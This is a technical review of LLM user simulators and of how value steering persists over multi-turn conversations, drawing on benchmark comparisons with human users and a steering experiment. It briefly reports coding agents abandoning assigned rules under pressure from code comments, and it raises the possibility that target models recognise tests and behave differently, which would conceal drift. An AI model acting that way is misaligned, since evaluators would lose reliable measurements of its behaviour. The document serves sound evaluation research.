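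A simulator may also describe itself correctly but act differently. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators' self-descriptions with their behaviour. The method is for personas drawn from ordinary chats, where nobody has recorded what the real person is like. The simulator first rates itself on six personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness. It then chooses what to do in 30 everyday situations, where each option has a preset score, and answers 18 open questions, which another model scores. The paper measures consistency as the correlation between the self-ratings and the behaviour scores.

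The researchers tested four models on 200 personas from real chats and 75 well-known people and fictional characters. For the well-known personas, consistency averaged 0.74 when the prompt contained only raw dialogue and 0.92 when it stated the persona's traits. For the personas from real chats, a written summary of the person generally worked better than the chat itself, though not for every model. These results favour describing the user's values directly in the simulator's instructions, as the specimen does.

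However, consistency doesn't show that the simulator is playing the right person. For the well-known personas, the researchers checked the self-ratings against trait ratings from an online community. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt stated the traits, but only about 0.30 when the model had to infer them from dialogue. A simulator can therefore be consistent about a personality it has partly guessed. All three sets of answers also come from the same model, so they may agree because of its general habits. The method still ranked the five ways of describing these personas in the same order as the community ratings did, so it is useful for comparing descriptions.

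Zhang and colleagues didn't measure change over a conversation. A persistence test could measure it by giving copies of the simulator the same self-rating questions and situations at turns 1, 5 and 10. If the self-ratings held steady while the choices moved toward leaving, researchers couldn't detect the change just by asking the simulated user about its values.

### Checks to report

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes the user simulator as part of the measuring apparatus, so a persistence test should report the simulator's errors too. The most useful figure is how well the simulator keeps to its role at each turn, shown beside the target's adherence and separately for steered and unsteered runs. Mehri and colleagues' list of parts is a good starting point, but each message should be scored afresh. If a failure is recorded permanently, the simulator's curve can only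 fall, even if the simulated user returns to its role.

The check itself needs testing. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) planted ten kinds of failure in simulated users, including changed goals, missing constraints and acceptance of broken work. Evaluation methods from three earlier studies caught only five or six of them. Combined, those methods gave higher scores to users told to accept broken work than to unaltered ones. The paper's own measures caught all ten. For the family example, a tester could plant a user who slowly comes to favor leaving and see whether the role score falls. The same runs would show how much such a user lowers the target's adherence.

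Repeating the test with a second simulator, preferably from another developer, shows whether the result depends on which model plays the user. In *AppWorld-UL*, changing the model simulating the user made little difference to one agent's two main scores, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points. Those scores measured task completion, however, and adherence to values may be more sensitive to the user's tone. Two simulators can also share a tendency to be agreeable, so role scores are still needed even when the curves match.

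Testers also need to decide before the runs which conversations to exclude. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks for five kinds of user error, including ending too soon, withholding necessary information and repeating requests the agent has already met, and reruns conversations that fail the check. A persistence test could adopt a similar rule, such as excluding any conversation in which the user says before turn 10 that the parents no longer matter. Whoever applies the rule shouldn't know which runs were steered. Because the target's replies can push the user out of role, the report should give the number of exclusions in each condition and the drift estimate with every conversation included.

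## How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user can keep to its role for ten turns and still behave unlike a person. Researchers have measured this difference by giving people and simulators the same tasks, or by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. None of the comparisons with people in this section steered the target model toward a user's values. Most measured whether the target completed a task or how highly people rated it, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a steered model keeps to a user's values over a long conversation.

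### People and simulators on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three people did each task, always with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

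The researchers combined six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of them count features of the user's messages, such as the share that contain a polite word. If M is the simulator's figure for a feature and H is the human figure, then:

- Similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7. Each of the four components is the average similarity across several such features.

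The fifth component compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers group the tasks by difficulty, find the gap between the two rates in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. This average is the calibration error, and the component's score is 100 minus the error in percentage points. For the sixth component, the model and the participants fill in the same survey about the same conversations, and a smaller average difference between their answers gives a higher score. The index is the unweighted average of all six components.

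Comparing the groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, a realistic ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions, hedging and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
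| Task outcomes (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 16.7-point gap between the two totals, and ratings account for almost 4. A persistence test that uses a separate judge doesn't need the simulated user's ratings, so the total can be a poor guide for choosing a simulator. Reactions to errors probably matter more, because they determine what happens after the target departs from the value profile. DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people on that component, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only about 45.

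That component is also one of the least certain, because Zhou and colleagues counted words of frustration, accusations and changes of approach in all the user's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. Their examples show the difference more directly. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help identifying the right booking and told the agent to add bags to the wrong one.

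Simulators also tended to give more information at the start. A person returning an air purifier took eight turns and offered details only when the agent asked. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, finished the same task in three turns. The researchers describe simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent, which succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

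More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Among OpenAI's models, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3 Haiku. The individual scores are already out of date, since all 31 models predate the strongest ones available in late 2026.

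The human data has weaknesses too. Participants played customers and had no real booking to lose. The researchers kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge passed for effort and role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had found acceptable. If this filter removes impatient people along with careless ones, the remaining participants will be more cooperative than real customers, and the measured gap between simulated users and people will be too small.

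### Changing the simulator and changing the people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the user, and ran all 115 tasks three times with each user model.

| Model playing the user | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
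| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The highest and lowest rates are almost 9 points apart, about three times the standard error of that difference. A developer could report this gap as an improvement in the agent, although the agent was the same throughout. The researchers could not tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable simulated user or had seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

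A simulator trained on real users' messages can have the opposite effect. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), assistants performed worse with UserLM-8b, a model trained to write as a user, than with GPT-4o playing the user. UserLM-8b's conversations were also more varied, with less predictable wording.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks. They measured each task's difficulty by the agent's success rate over five conversations with GPT-4o as the user, and chose three tasks at each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did four tasks each.

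With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, not far below the simulated average of 50%. The calibration error was larger than this gap, at 15.1 points, because large differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

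Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers put a task in the 0% group if it failed five times in a row, but further simulated conversations would probably have produced some successes. When they changed the simulator's instructions and sorted the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to another level, which suggests the levels are unstable. Zhou and colleagues, who grouped tasks by results from all their simulators, found an error of 8.1 points even between groups of people. The 15.1 points are therefore best compared with a baseline well above zero.

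The error also differed between groups of US participants.

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The agent did worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%, and its lower success with AAVE speakers accounts for roughly half of that group's calibration error. The gap between dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 33.4% of the time for AAVE speakers and 52.1% for speakers of the other dialect, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. The study recruited Black AAVE speakers and white speakers of the other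 dialect, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for participants in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. Researchers testing value profiles from several cultures therefore can't assume that a simulator validated with one group will represent the others equally well.

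The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Real users misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Simulated users make these mistakes less often, so the target is tested on them less.

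τ-bench measures success only roughly, because it mainly checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the right state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures.

When developers also train a model with a simulated user, the choice of simulator can affect how well the model works with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports an experiment in which small assistants were trained with different simulators. One assistant trained with an ordinary model told to play a user, and its scores with that simulator went up, but the 283 people who compared assistants preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to the untrained version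 58% of the time. Similarly, a steering method tuned to keep its effect over long conversations with one simulated user could fail to do so with people.

### Missing friction in ordinary chats

Customer service is a narrow setting, and most users who want a model to follow their values will have ordinary conversations with it. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 real chats from 16 areas, including mental health, job applications and travel. They summarised the task in each chat, then had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Their method, realsim, compares the real and simulated chats on eight dimensions, such as the user's feedback, emotions and personal disclosures.

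Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The six simulators made by prompting ordinary models wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators generally gave the assistant much more positive feedback than real users did, and told it more about their relationships, past actions and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users leave out much of the friction in real conversations, and that tests using them may overestimate how well assistants perform.

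Giving a simulator a persona that fitted the task made its personal disclosure differ more from that of real users. For GPT-5.2, the distance rose from 58.0 with a generic persona to 91.5 with a specific one, and the other two prompted models changed in the same direction. This is a problem for value profiles, because a simulated user needs some description of the person, and whatever it discloses may give the target model further cues about the profile.

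UserLM-8b was closest to real users on most dimensions, although it wrote only 90 words per conversation and its messages were repetitive. Its training data came from one of the two collections that supplied the real chats, which gave it an advantage. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks it scored 62.0, below many prompted models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Training on real messages helps a model write like a user, but a small model trained this way may be worse at following a detailed role. A persistence test needs a simulated user that can do both.

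The real and simulated users in realsim also talked to different assistants. The real users had mostly older chatbots, so some of their complaints may reflect worse answers. That could explain part of the difference in feedback, but it is less likely to explain why the simulators wrote two to fourteen times as much.

Simulated users may also speak more often than people. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests assistants that help users in interactive visual worlds, people averaged 5.9 words per utterance and simulated users 7.4. The simulated users also spoke and responded much more frequently, and often described what they were about to do. Checking only message length would have missed both of these differences.

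Asking a language model which conversations are better cannot replace these comparisons. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851, compared with 0.772 for a human reference set. *ToolTurns* attributes the gap mainly to the simulated users' longer conversations and more elaborate messages, which the scoring rules rewarded, and warns against treating the higher score as a sign of greater realism.

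### A replication with simulated users

A persistence test also depends on how readily the user accepts what the target says. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., an earlier experiment on this question. In the original, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The questions came from five subjects, and the AI sounded strongly, moderately or weakly certain, which gives 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination of subject and certainty.

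Some of the simulated users made nearly the same choice every time. When the AI sounded weakly certain about college mathematics, people relied on it 14.6% of the time. As simulated users, Phi-3.5-mini relied on it 83.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B never did.

The researchers then used a more careful method, reading the probabilities that models gave to the two options and swapping the order of the options. The best model, Mistral Small, was still wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average, and its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculated that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5 points for these differences. They also calculated that assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6 points, so for this purpose the simulated users were worse than having no data.

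Qwen2.5-72B put the 15 conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points on average. Similarly, a simulator might show which of two steering methods has the longer-lasting effect, but not how much of either effect remains.

This replication tested single decisions by fairly old open-weight models, and the original study had not published which questions went with which level of certainty. The replication provides little evidence of how a current model would behave over ten turns.

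### When simulators reproduce human ratings

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the best case for simulated users in *SimulatorArena*. They paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. The assistant tutored mathematics in 450 of these and helped write a document, such as an email or a blog post, in the other 459. Afterwards each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the assistants. To compare its ratings with people's, the researchers averaged them within 27 groups for each task, one for each combination of assistant and either difficulty level or document type.

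| How GPT-4o played the user | Correlation with human ratings, tutoring | Correlation with human ratings, documents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions, with reasoning before each message | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| The same with a user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles described how a person wrote and interacted, for example whether they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. The best profile for tutoring covered only interaction style, while the best one for documents also included the person's writing style, knowledge and preferences. Adding detail made the simulators less likely to follow each point about interaction style.

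Replacing the person with a simulator explains only part of the remaining disagreement. When the same model rated the original human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Using a simulated user lowered the tutoring correlation only to 0.77. The drop was larger for documents, where people bring more of their own ideas and tastes. Advice based on a person's values is probably closer to the document case.

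People also disagree with one another. Among pairs of participants who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, 41.9% gave ratings more than a point apart. So a simulator can't be expected to match one person's rating closely, and a correlation over group averages doesn't require it to.

Several features of the study made high correlations easier to obtain. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the simulator had information that testers won't have for a new user. The nine assistants also ranged from small models to the best of 2024. In document writing, people rated all but two weak assistants similarly, and the gap between those two and the rest may have produced much of the correlation. When the researchers later tested 18 assistants with their best simulators, 17 had interaction ratings between 8.82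 and 9.10 for documents, a range so narrow that the differences are hard to interpret.

A simulated conversation with a profile still cost only about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents when a person took part. Dou and colleagues' results support using simulators to rank assistants on tasks like these, especially when the assistants differ widely in quality. They don't establish that a simulator can measure a gradual change within one conversation, because the ratings covered each conversation as a whole.

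### Why asking for more friction can overshoot

In a test on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator less agreeable by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The User-Sim Index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

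Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated user to one or two polite expressions per conversation. This reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Specifying the simulated user's country reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans.

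The clearest example of overshooting comes from conversations between several people. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had models continue 300 extracts from real meetings and debates, writing the next 30 turns for all the speakers. An automated judge rated how collaborative the continuations were from 1 to 10. A second set of instructions required the models to include disagreements, interruptions, misunderstandings and similar behaviour about as often as the real speakers had.

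| Who produced the next 30 turns | Ordinary instructions | Told to match the speakers' rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| The real speakers | 5.7 | |

These figures are for models that wrote one turn at a time. All three models were far too collaborative by default and not collaborative enough with the second instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human conversations brought its average score to 5.7, matching people's, but it repeated itself much more than they did.

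A more promising approach specifies what the user would object to rather than how often they would object. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulators from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. For each recording, a model listed what the programmer wanted, what they would accept and what had prompted each request. During a new session, the simulated user checks the agent's latest work against this list before replying, and objects only if there is a reason to.

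To test this, the researchers replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the real programmer had criticised, and another told to avoid them. A good simulator should make the second agent look better, since that agent gives the user less to correct. The second agent won 66.3% of the comparisons with SWE-WhatIf, where chance is 50%. It won 55.6% with a simulator that chose from the programmer's recorded messages, which wasn't significantly better than chance. That simulator often had no suitable message when the agent did something new. In 96.1% of its replays, at least once it just accepted the work or told the agent to continue, compared with 5.6% for SWE-WhatIf.

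For the family example, a tester could interview people who fit the profile and record which suggestions they reject and why. The simulated user could then object only when the target proposes leaving before anyone can cover the shop.

### What this could mean for persistence

These results concern tasks, ratings and style, not fading values, so what follows is inference from them. No published study seems to measure the persistence of steering with both real and simulated users, although a thorough search might find one. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) illustrates the limits of the usual evidence. A language model played the user while researchers tracked how far unsteered target models drifted from their default assistant persona. A person read every transcript to check that it was natural, but a natural transcript doesn't show that a real user would have caused the same amount of drift.

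Suppose the user in the family example sometimes argues against the target's advice, with messages such as "But I'd hate myself for turning this down." Using invented numbers, suppose also that the target's adherence starts at 0.90. It falls by 0.05 by turn 10 because of the length of the conversation, and by another 0.05 for every message that argues against the profile.

| User | Messages arguing against the profile | Adherence at turn 10 | Net drift |
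|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant simulator | 0 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Person | 2 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Simulator told to press every turn | 9 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

Compared with the decline that the person would have caused, the compliant simulator produces a third as much and the insistent one more than three times as much. Adding an unsteered baseline wouldn't correct either estimate, because it would be tested with the same unrealistic user.

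An agreeable simulated user can also make fading look worse, because it is less likely than a person who holds the profile's values to object when the model slips and so give it a chance to recover. Whether the test overstates or understates fading therefore depends on whether real users would mostly defend the profile or argue against it.

Differences between simulated users and people are a problem when they grow during the conversation. A constant difference, such as a simulator raising adherence by 0.10 at every turn, would leave net drift unchanged. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the difference can grow. When their simulator wrote a single reply within the real conversation, its similarity to the programmer's reply was 53.2 out of 100. When it wrote three replies in a row, so that the later ones followed its own messages, the similarity was 44.9. A check of single messages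 would overestimate how realistic such a simulator is at turn 10.

It is also unclear whether target models recognise simulated users and behave differently because they suspect a test. The comparisons above weren't designed to answer this. The long, polite messages they describe would give a model some clues, which would accumulate over a conversation. If a model that suspected a test followed its instructions more carefully, adherence could rise at later turns and conceal fading. Testers could look for this by using branch probes at several turns to ask the target whether it thinks the user is a person, in conversations with both simulated users and real people.

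Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. In a persistence test, people and simulated users could talk to the same steered and unsteered models, from the same starting situation and for the same number of turns. At Dou and colleagues' prices, 100 human conversations would cost about $600, and longer ones would cost more. Ideally, the people would hold the values in the profile and have a decision of their own to make, since someone playing a part has less reason to object to advice that conflicts with the profile.

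## An experiment in which user and steering favour opposite values

People argue back more than most simulated users do, so it matters how a steered model behaves when the user favours the opposite value. Liscio and colleagues tested this by having the simulated user favour either the value they steered the model toward or its opposite. Few other studies use a live simulated user to measure steering toward values at each turn.

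### Two trade-offs and seven conditions

The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places ten basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Liscio and colleagues chose two trade-offs, self-direction against security and universalism against power, and treated both values in each as legitimate.

Each trade-off had five scenarios. In the first set, the user might be considering leaving a stable job or spending savings on a personal project. In the second, the user might have to choose between funding their own department and funding an initiative that benefits the whole organisation.

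The first user message in each scenario is the same in every condition, and Gemma-4-31B, playing the user, writes the other nine. In the career scenario, the user first describes a stable job and a more independent but less predictable opportunity, and asks which to choose. The simulated user's preference can't affect the first reply, so without steering that reply shows which value the model favours by default. The three target models, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, leaned toward self-direction and universalism.

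| | User told to favour neither value | User favours the default value | User favours the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Unsteered baseline | User only | User only |
| Steering toward the default value | Not run | Agreement | Conflict |
| Steering toward the opposite value | Not run | Conflict | Agreement |

The researchers steered the models in four ways. One was a system prompt naming the value. An adaptive version of this had another model rate each reply from −2 to 2 and added an instruction to bring the emphasis back if the reply had drifted. The other two were contrastive activation addition, which changes the model's activations, and an adaptive version of it that also responds to drift. The researchers ran each scenario with five random seeds, so each result for one model and trade-off comes from 25 conversations. The main experiment included 2,850 conversations.

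Two cells in the table are empty because no steered model talked to a neutral user. The experiment therefore can't show how much the steering fades simply because the conversation gets longer.

### From activations to a score

To score the replies, Liscio and colleagues used a linear probe, which estimates a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's activations. They trained one for each target model on about 67,000 texts that people or language models had labelled with Schwartz's values. After each reply, the probe gives a score for each value. The researchers standardise the two scores in the trade-off, so that both are in standard deviations, and subtract one from the other:

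- A_t = standardised score for the default value − standardised score for the opposite value

They then report the average over ten turns and the net drift. A positive A_t always means self-direction or universalism, so a model steered toward security should have a negative score. For that model, a positive net drift means the steering is weakening.

Because A_t is a difference, a fall of one point may mean that the model is expressing less self-direction, more security, or both. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the two don't always change together. It compared the directions that contrastive activation addition finds for 20 values with the positions of those values on Schwartz's circle. The correlation was 0.46 in a base version of Qwen3.5-9B but only 0.24 after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests.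 Liscio and colleagues' target models were all instruction-tuned.

### The default value usually prevails

When only the user favoured a value, the target model tended to move toward it. Steering in the same direction added little, except that the two prompting methods had some further effect on Llama-3.1-70B.

When the steering and the user favoured opposite values, the average score was on the side of the model's default value in 39 of 48 cases (two conflict conditions, four methods, three models and two trade-offs). This was true whether the steering or the user favoured that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines whether the steering or the user prevails.

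But this count shows only where a model ended up, not how far it moved. Suppose a model averages 0.80 without steering and 0.10 when steered toward the opposite value. Steering has removed most of the original lean, yet the case still counts as a win for the default. The 48 cases also share three models and ten scenarios, so they are far from independent.

Studies that measure how far models' choices shift find a more complicated pattern. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options with no cue, a cue toward one option, or a matching cue toward the other. The strength of a model's preference without a cue explained only about 16% of the variation in how unequal the two cues' effects were. On two sets of questions, models with stronger preferences were easier to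 push away from those preferences, while on another set they were easier to push further toward them.

These were single choices with no conflict between steering and user, but they are compatible with the 39 cases. A model can be easy to move away from its default and still finish on the default's side of zero. It may also have little room to move further toward a value it already supports, which could explain why steering that agreed with the user added so little. *VALUEFLOW* reports such a ceiling for security, which models endorsed strongly by default. In Liscio and colleagues' scenarios, models favoured self-direction over security, so a model's default depends on which values are being compared.

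Coding agents provide evidence that defaults matter over many steps. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a rule favouring one value, such as efficiency over security, and then 12 programming requests in random order. In half of the conditions, the code comments contained arguments for the other value. The researchers tested three pairs of values in both directions and used a program to check whether the agent's code broke the rule.

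When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments urged security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of the ten runs at first, but in all ten by the ninth request. When the values were reversed, it rarely broke the rule. Grok Code Fast 1 showed a different preference and drifted from a privacy rule toward usefulness.

This design includes steering without opposing pressure, which Liscio and colleagues' experiment lacked. When told to favour usefulness over privacy, GPT-5 mini kept to the rule in nearly every run without the comments. With the comments, it had broken the rule by the end of nearly every run. The number of requests alone can't explain that difference. However, Saebo and colleagues infer which values a model holds strongly partly from the drift itself, so they can't use those values as an independent explanation of the drift. Liscio and colleagues measured the default separately,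 in unsteered conversations.

### Qwen3-14B against a user who wants security

When a system prompt favoured self-direction and the user favoured security, the result for Qwen3-14B depended heavily on the choice of baseline. The score fell from 2.10 to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the second turn, stayed in that range and ended at 0.14. Its average must therefore be between 0.30 and 0.57, of which the first reply contributes 0.21.

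Net drift was −1.96. Subtracting the net drift of another condition leaves a different amount each time, and each remainder answers a different question.

| Condition subtracted | Its net drift | What remains of −1.96 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, user favours neither value | −0.87 | −1.09 | How much do the steering and the opposing user together add to ordinary drift? |
| No steering, user favours security | −1.18 | −0.78 | How much does the steering effect shrink with this user? |
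| Same steering, user also favours self-direction | −1.39 | −0.57 | How much does a user who opposes the steering add, compared with one who agrees? |

We can't tell from the −1.09 whether the steering or the user's preference caused the extra fall, because both changed. The −0.78 is closest to what a persistence test is meant to measure. Both runs had a user with the same instructions, so the −0.78 is the change in the steering effect from the first turn to the last.

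The score fell by 1.39 even when the user agreed with the steering. That is 71% of the fall with an opposing user, so opposition can't be the main cause. The questions may partly explain the fall, since the first message asks the model to choose between two options, while later ones often ask about details such as savings or insurance.

These figures still don't show what share of the steering effect remained, because that depends on the unsteered score at the first turn. If that score was 1.00, the steering effect fell from 1.10 to 0.32, so 29% remained. If it was 1.30, the effect fell from 0.80 to 0.02, so almost none remained.

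The scores fell just after the user first expressed a preference and showed no clear decline after that, so this looks more like a single drop than gradual fading.

Scores in individual conversations also fluctuated much more than the average curve, changing by 1.02 points on average from one turn to the next in this condition. A rough calculation from these changes suggests that each remainder in the table has a standard error of at least a third of a point, so the −0.57 could easily be due to chance.

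Qwen3-14B was the extreme case. With the same kind of prompt and user, Llama-3.1-70B declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83 and did not decline.

### Fluent drift and repetitive collapse

Prompting and activation steering failed in different ways. A judge model scored each reply for coherence out of 100. The ranges below cover both users who agreed with the steering and users who opposed it.

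| Model and steered value | Unsteered | System prompt | Contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, self-direction | 83.5 | 81.8 to 84.7 | 86.0 to 87.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, security | 83.5 | 78.5 to 80.4 | 21.5 to 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, universalism | 93.0 | 92.7 to 92.8 | 23.1 to 24.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, power | 93.0 | 92.7 to 92.8 | 84.8 to 88.4 |

Prompted replies stayed fluent in both directions, so a user would have no obvious sign that the values had shifted. Activation steering worked in one direction but produced endless repetition in the other. The model's default doesn't predict which direction fails, because Qwen3-14B failed when steered against its default and Llama-3.1-8B failed when steered toward it. A researcher who tested only self-direction on Qwen3-14B would have missed the problem.

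Liscio and colleagues also report that models revert less under activation steering than under prompting. Some of this apparent stability comes from repetition, because a model that repeats itself gets nearly the same score every turn. In one conversation, they steered Llama-3.1-70B toward security while the user favoured self-direction. The first reply was a sensible list of things to consider and the fifth was mostly the words "lack of" repeated, yet both scored 0.87.

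A fairer comparison is Llama-3.1-8B steered toward power with a user who agreed, where all four methods produced readable text. The scores moved toward power for three or four turns. With the plain system prompt, they then reversed and were on the universalism side by turn 7. With the two activation methods, they drifted back toward zero without a lasting reversal, and with the adaptive prompt they stayed on the power side throughout. Activation steering lasted longer than the plain prompt here, but the adaptive prompt did at least as well. In the trade-off between self-direction and security, activation steering had no such advantage over the plain prompt.

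The collapse also depends on steering strength. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B toward security with a user who agreed, coherence was 90.3 at strength 3, 28.5 at strength 4 and 11.6 at strength 5. They used strength 4 for the main results because it was the lowest of the three that clearly changed the value scores. Going from 4 to 5 reduced coherence further but moved the average value score only from −0.33 to −0.35.

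Steering against a model's default can also have an effect that neither score would measure. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes voice conversations in which a model had to argue either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it relied less on evidence, hedged more and changed the subject more often. A model steered toward security could similarly become vague instead of drifting toward self-direction.

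### User pressure as an experimental variable

Liscio and colleagues varied the direction of the user's pressure but not its strength, kind or timing. In their sample conversation, a user who favours security repeatedly raises worries about salary, insurance and emergencies. This pressure starts with the second message and continues, so it accumulates as the conversation gets longer.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested how pressure from a user affects a model's factual answers. The study asked seven models questions that each model answered consistently, then had a simulated user argue for a different answer. In some conversations the pressure grew from turn to turn, and in others the user applied it once, at one level. To measure how often answers changed without pressure, the study also included a neutral user who only asked the model to check its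 answer again.

Stronger wording made little difference, but citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven models more likely to give in. The kind of pressure may therefore matter more than its strength, though the result could differ for values, where a citation proves less.

A persistence test could similarly vary when the simulated user starts to oppose the steering. In some conversations the user would stay neutral until turn 7 and then favour the opposite value, while in others it would favour that value from turn 2. The user's opposition couldn't explain any decline in scores before turn 7 in the first group. Comparing how far scores fall after the first opposing message in each group would show whether steering is easier to overcome late in a conversation.

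Basta and colleagues' users were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so a model that never gave in didn't automatically get a good score. A test with value profiles similarly needs to distinguish a passing mood from a change in the user's values. Suppose the user with the family shop has a profile that puts duty to parents first, but now keeps talking about how much they want to leave. The model should probably keep to the profile if they are just tired after a bad week, but if they have changed their mind, keeping to it means ignoring what they now value.

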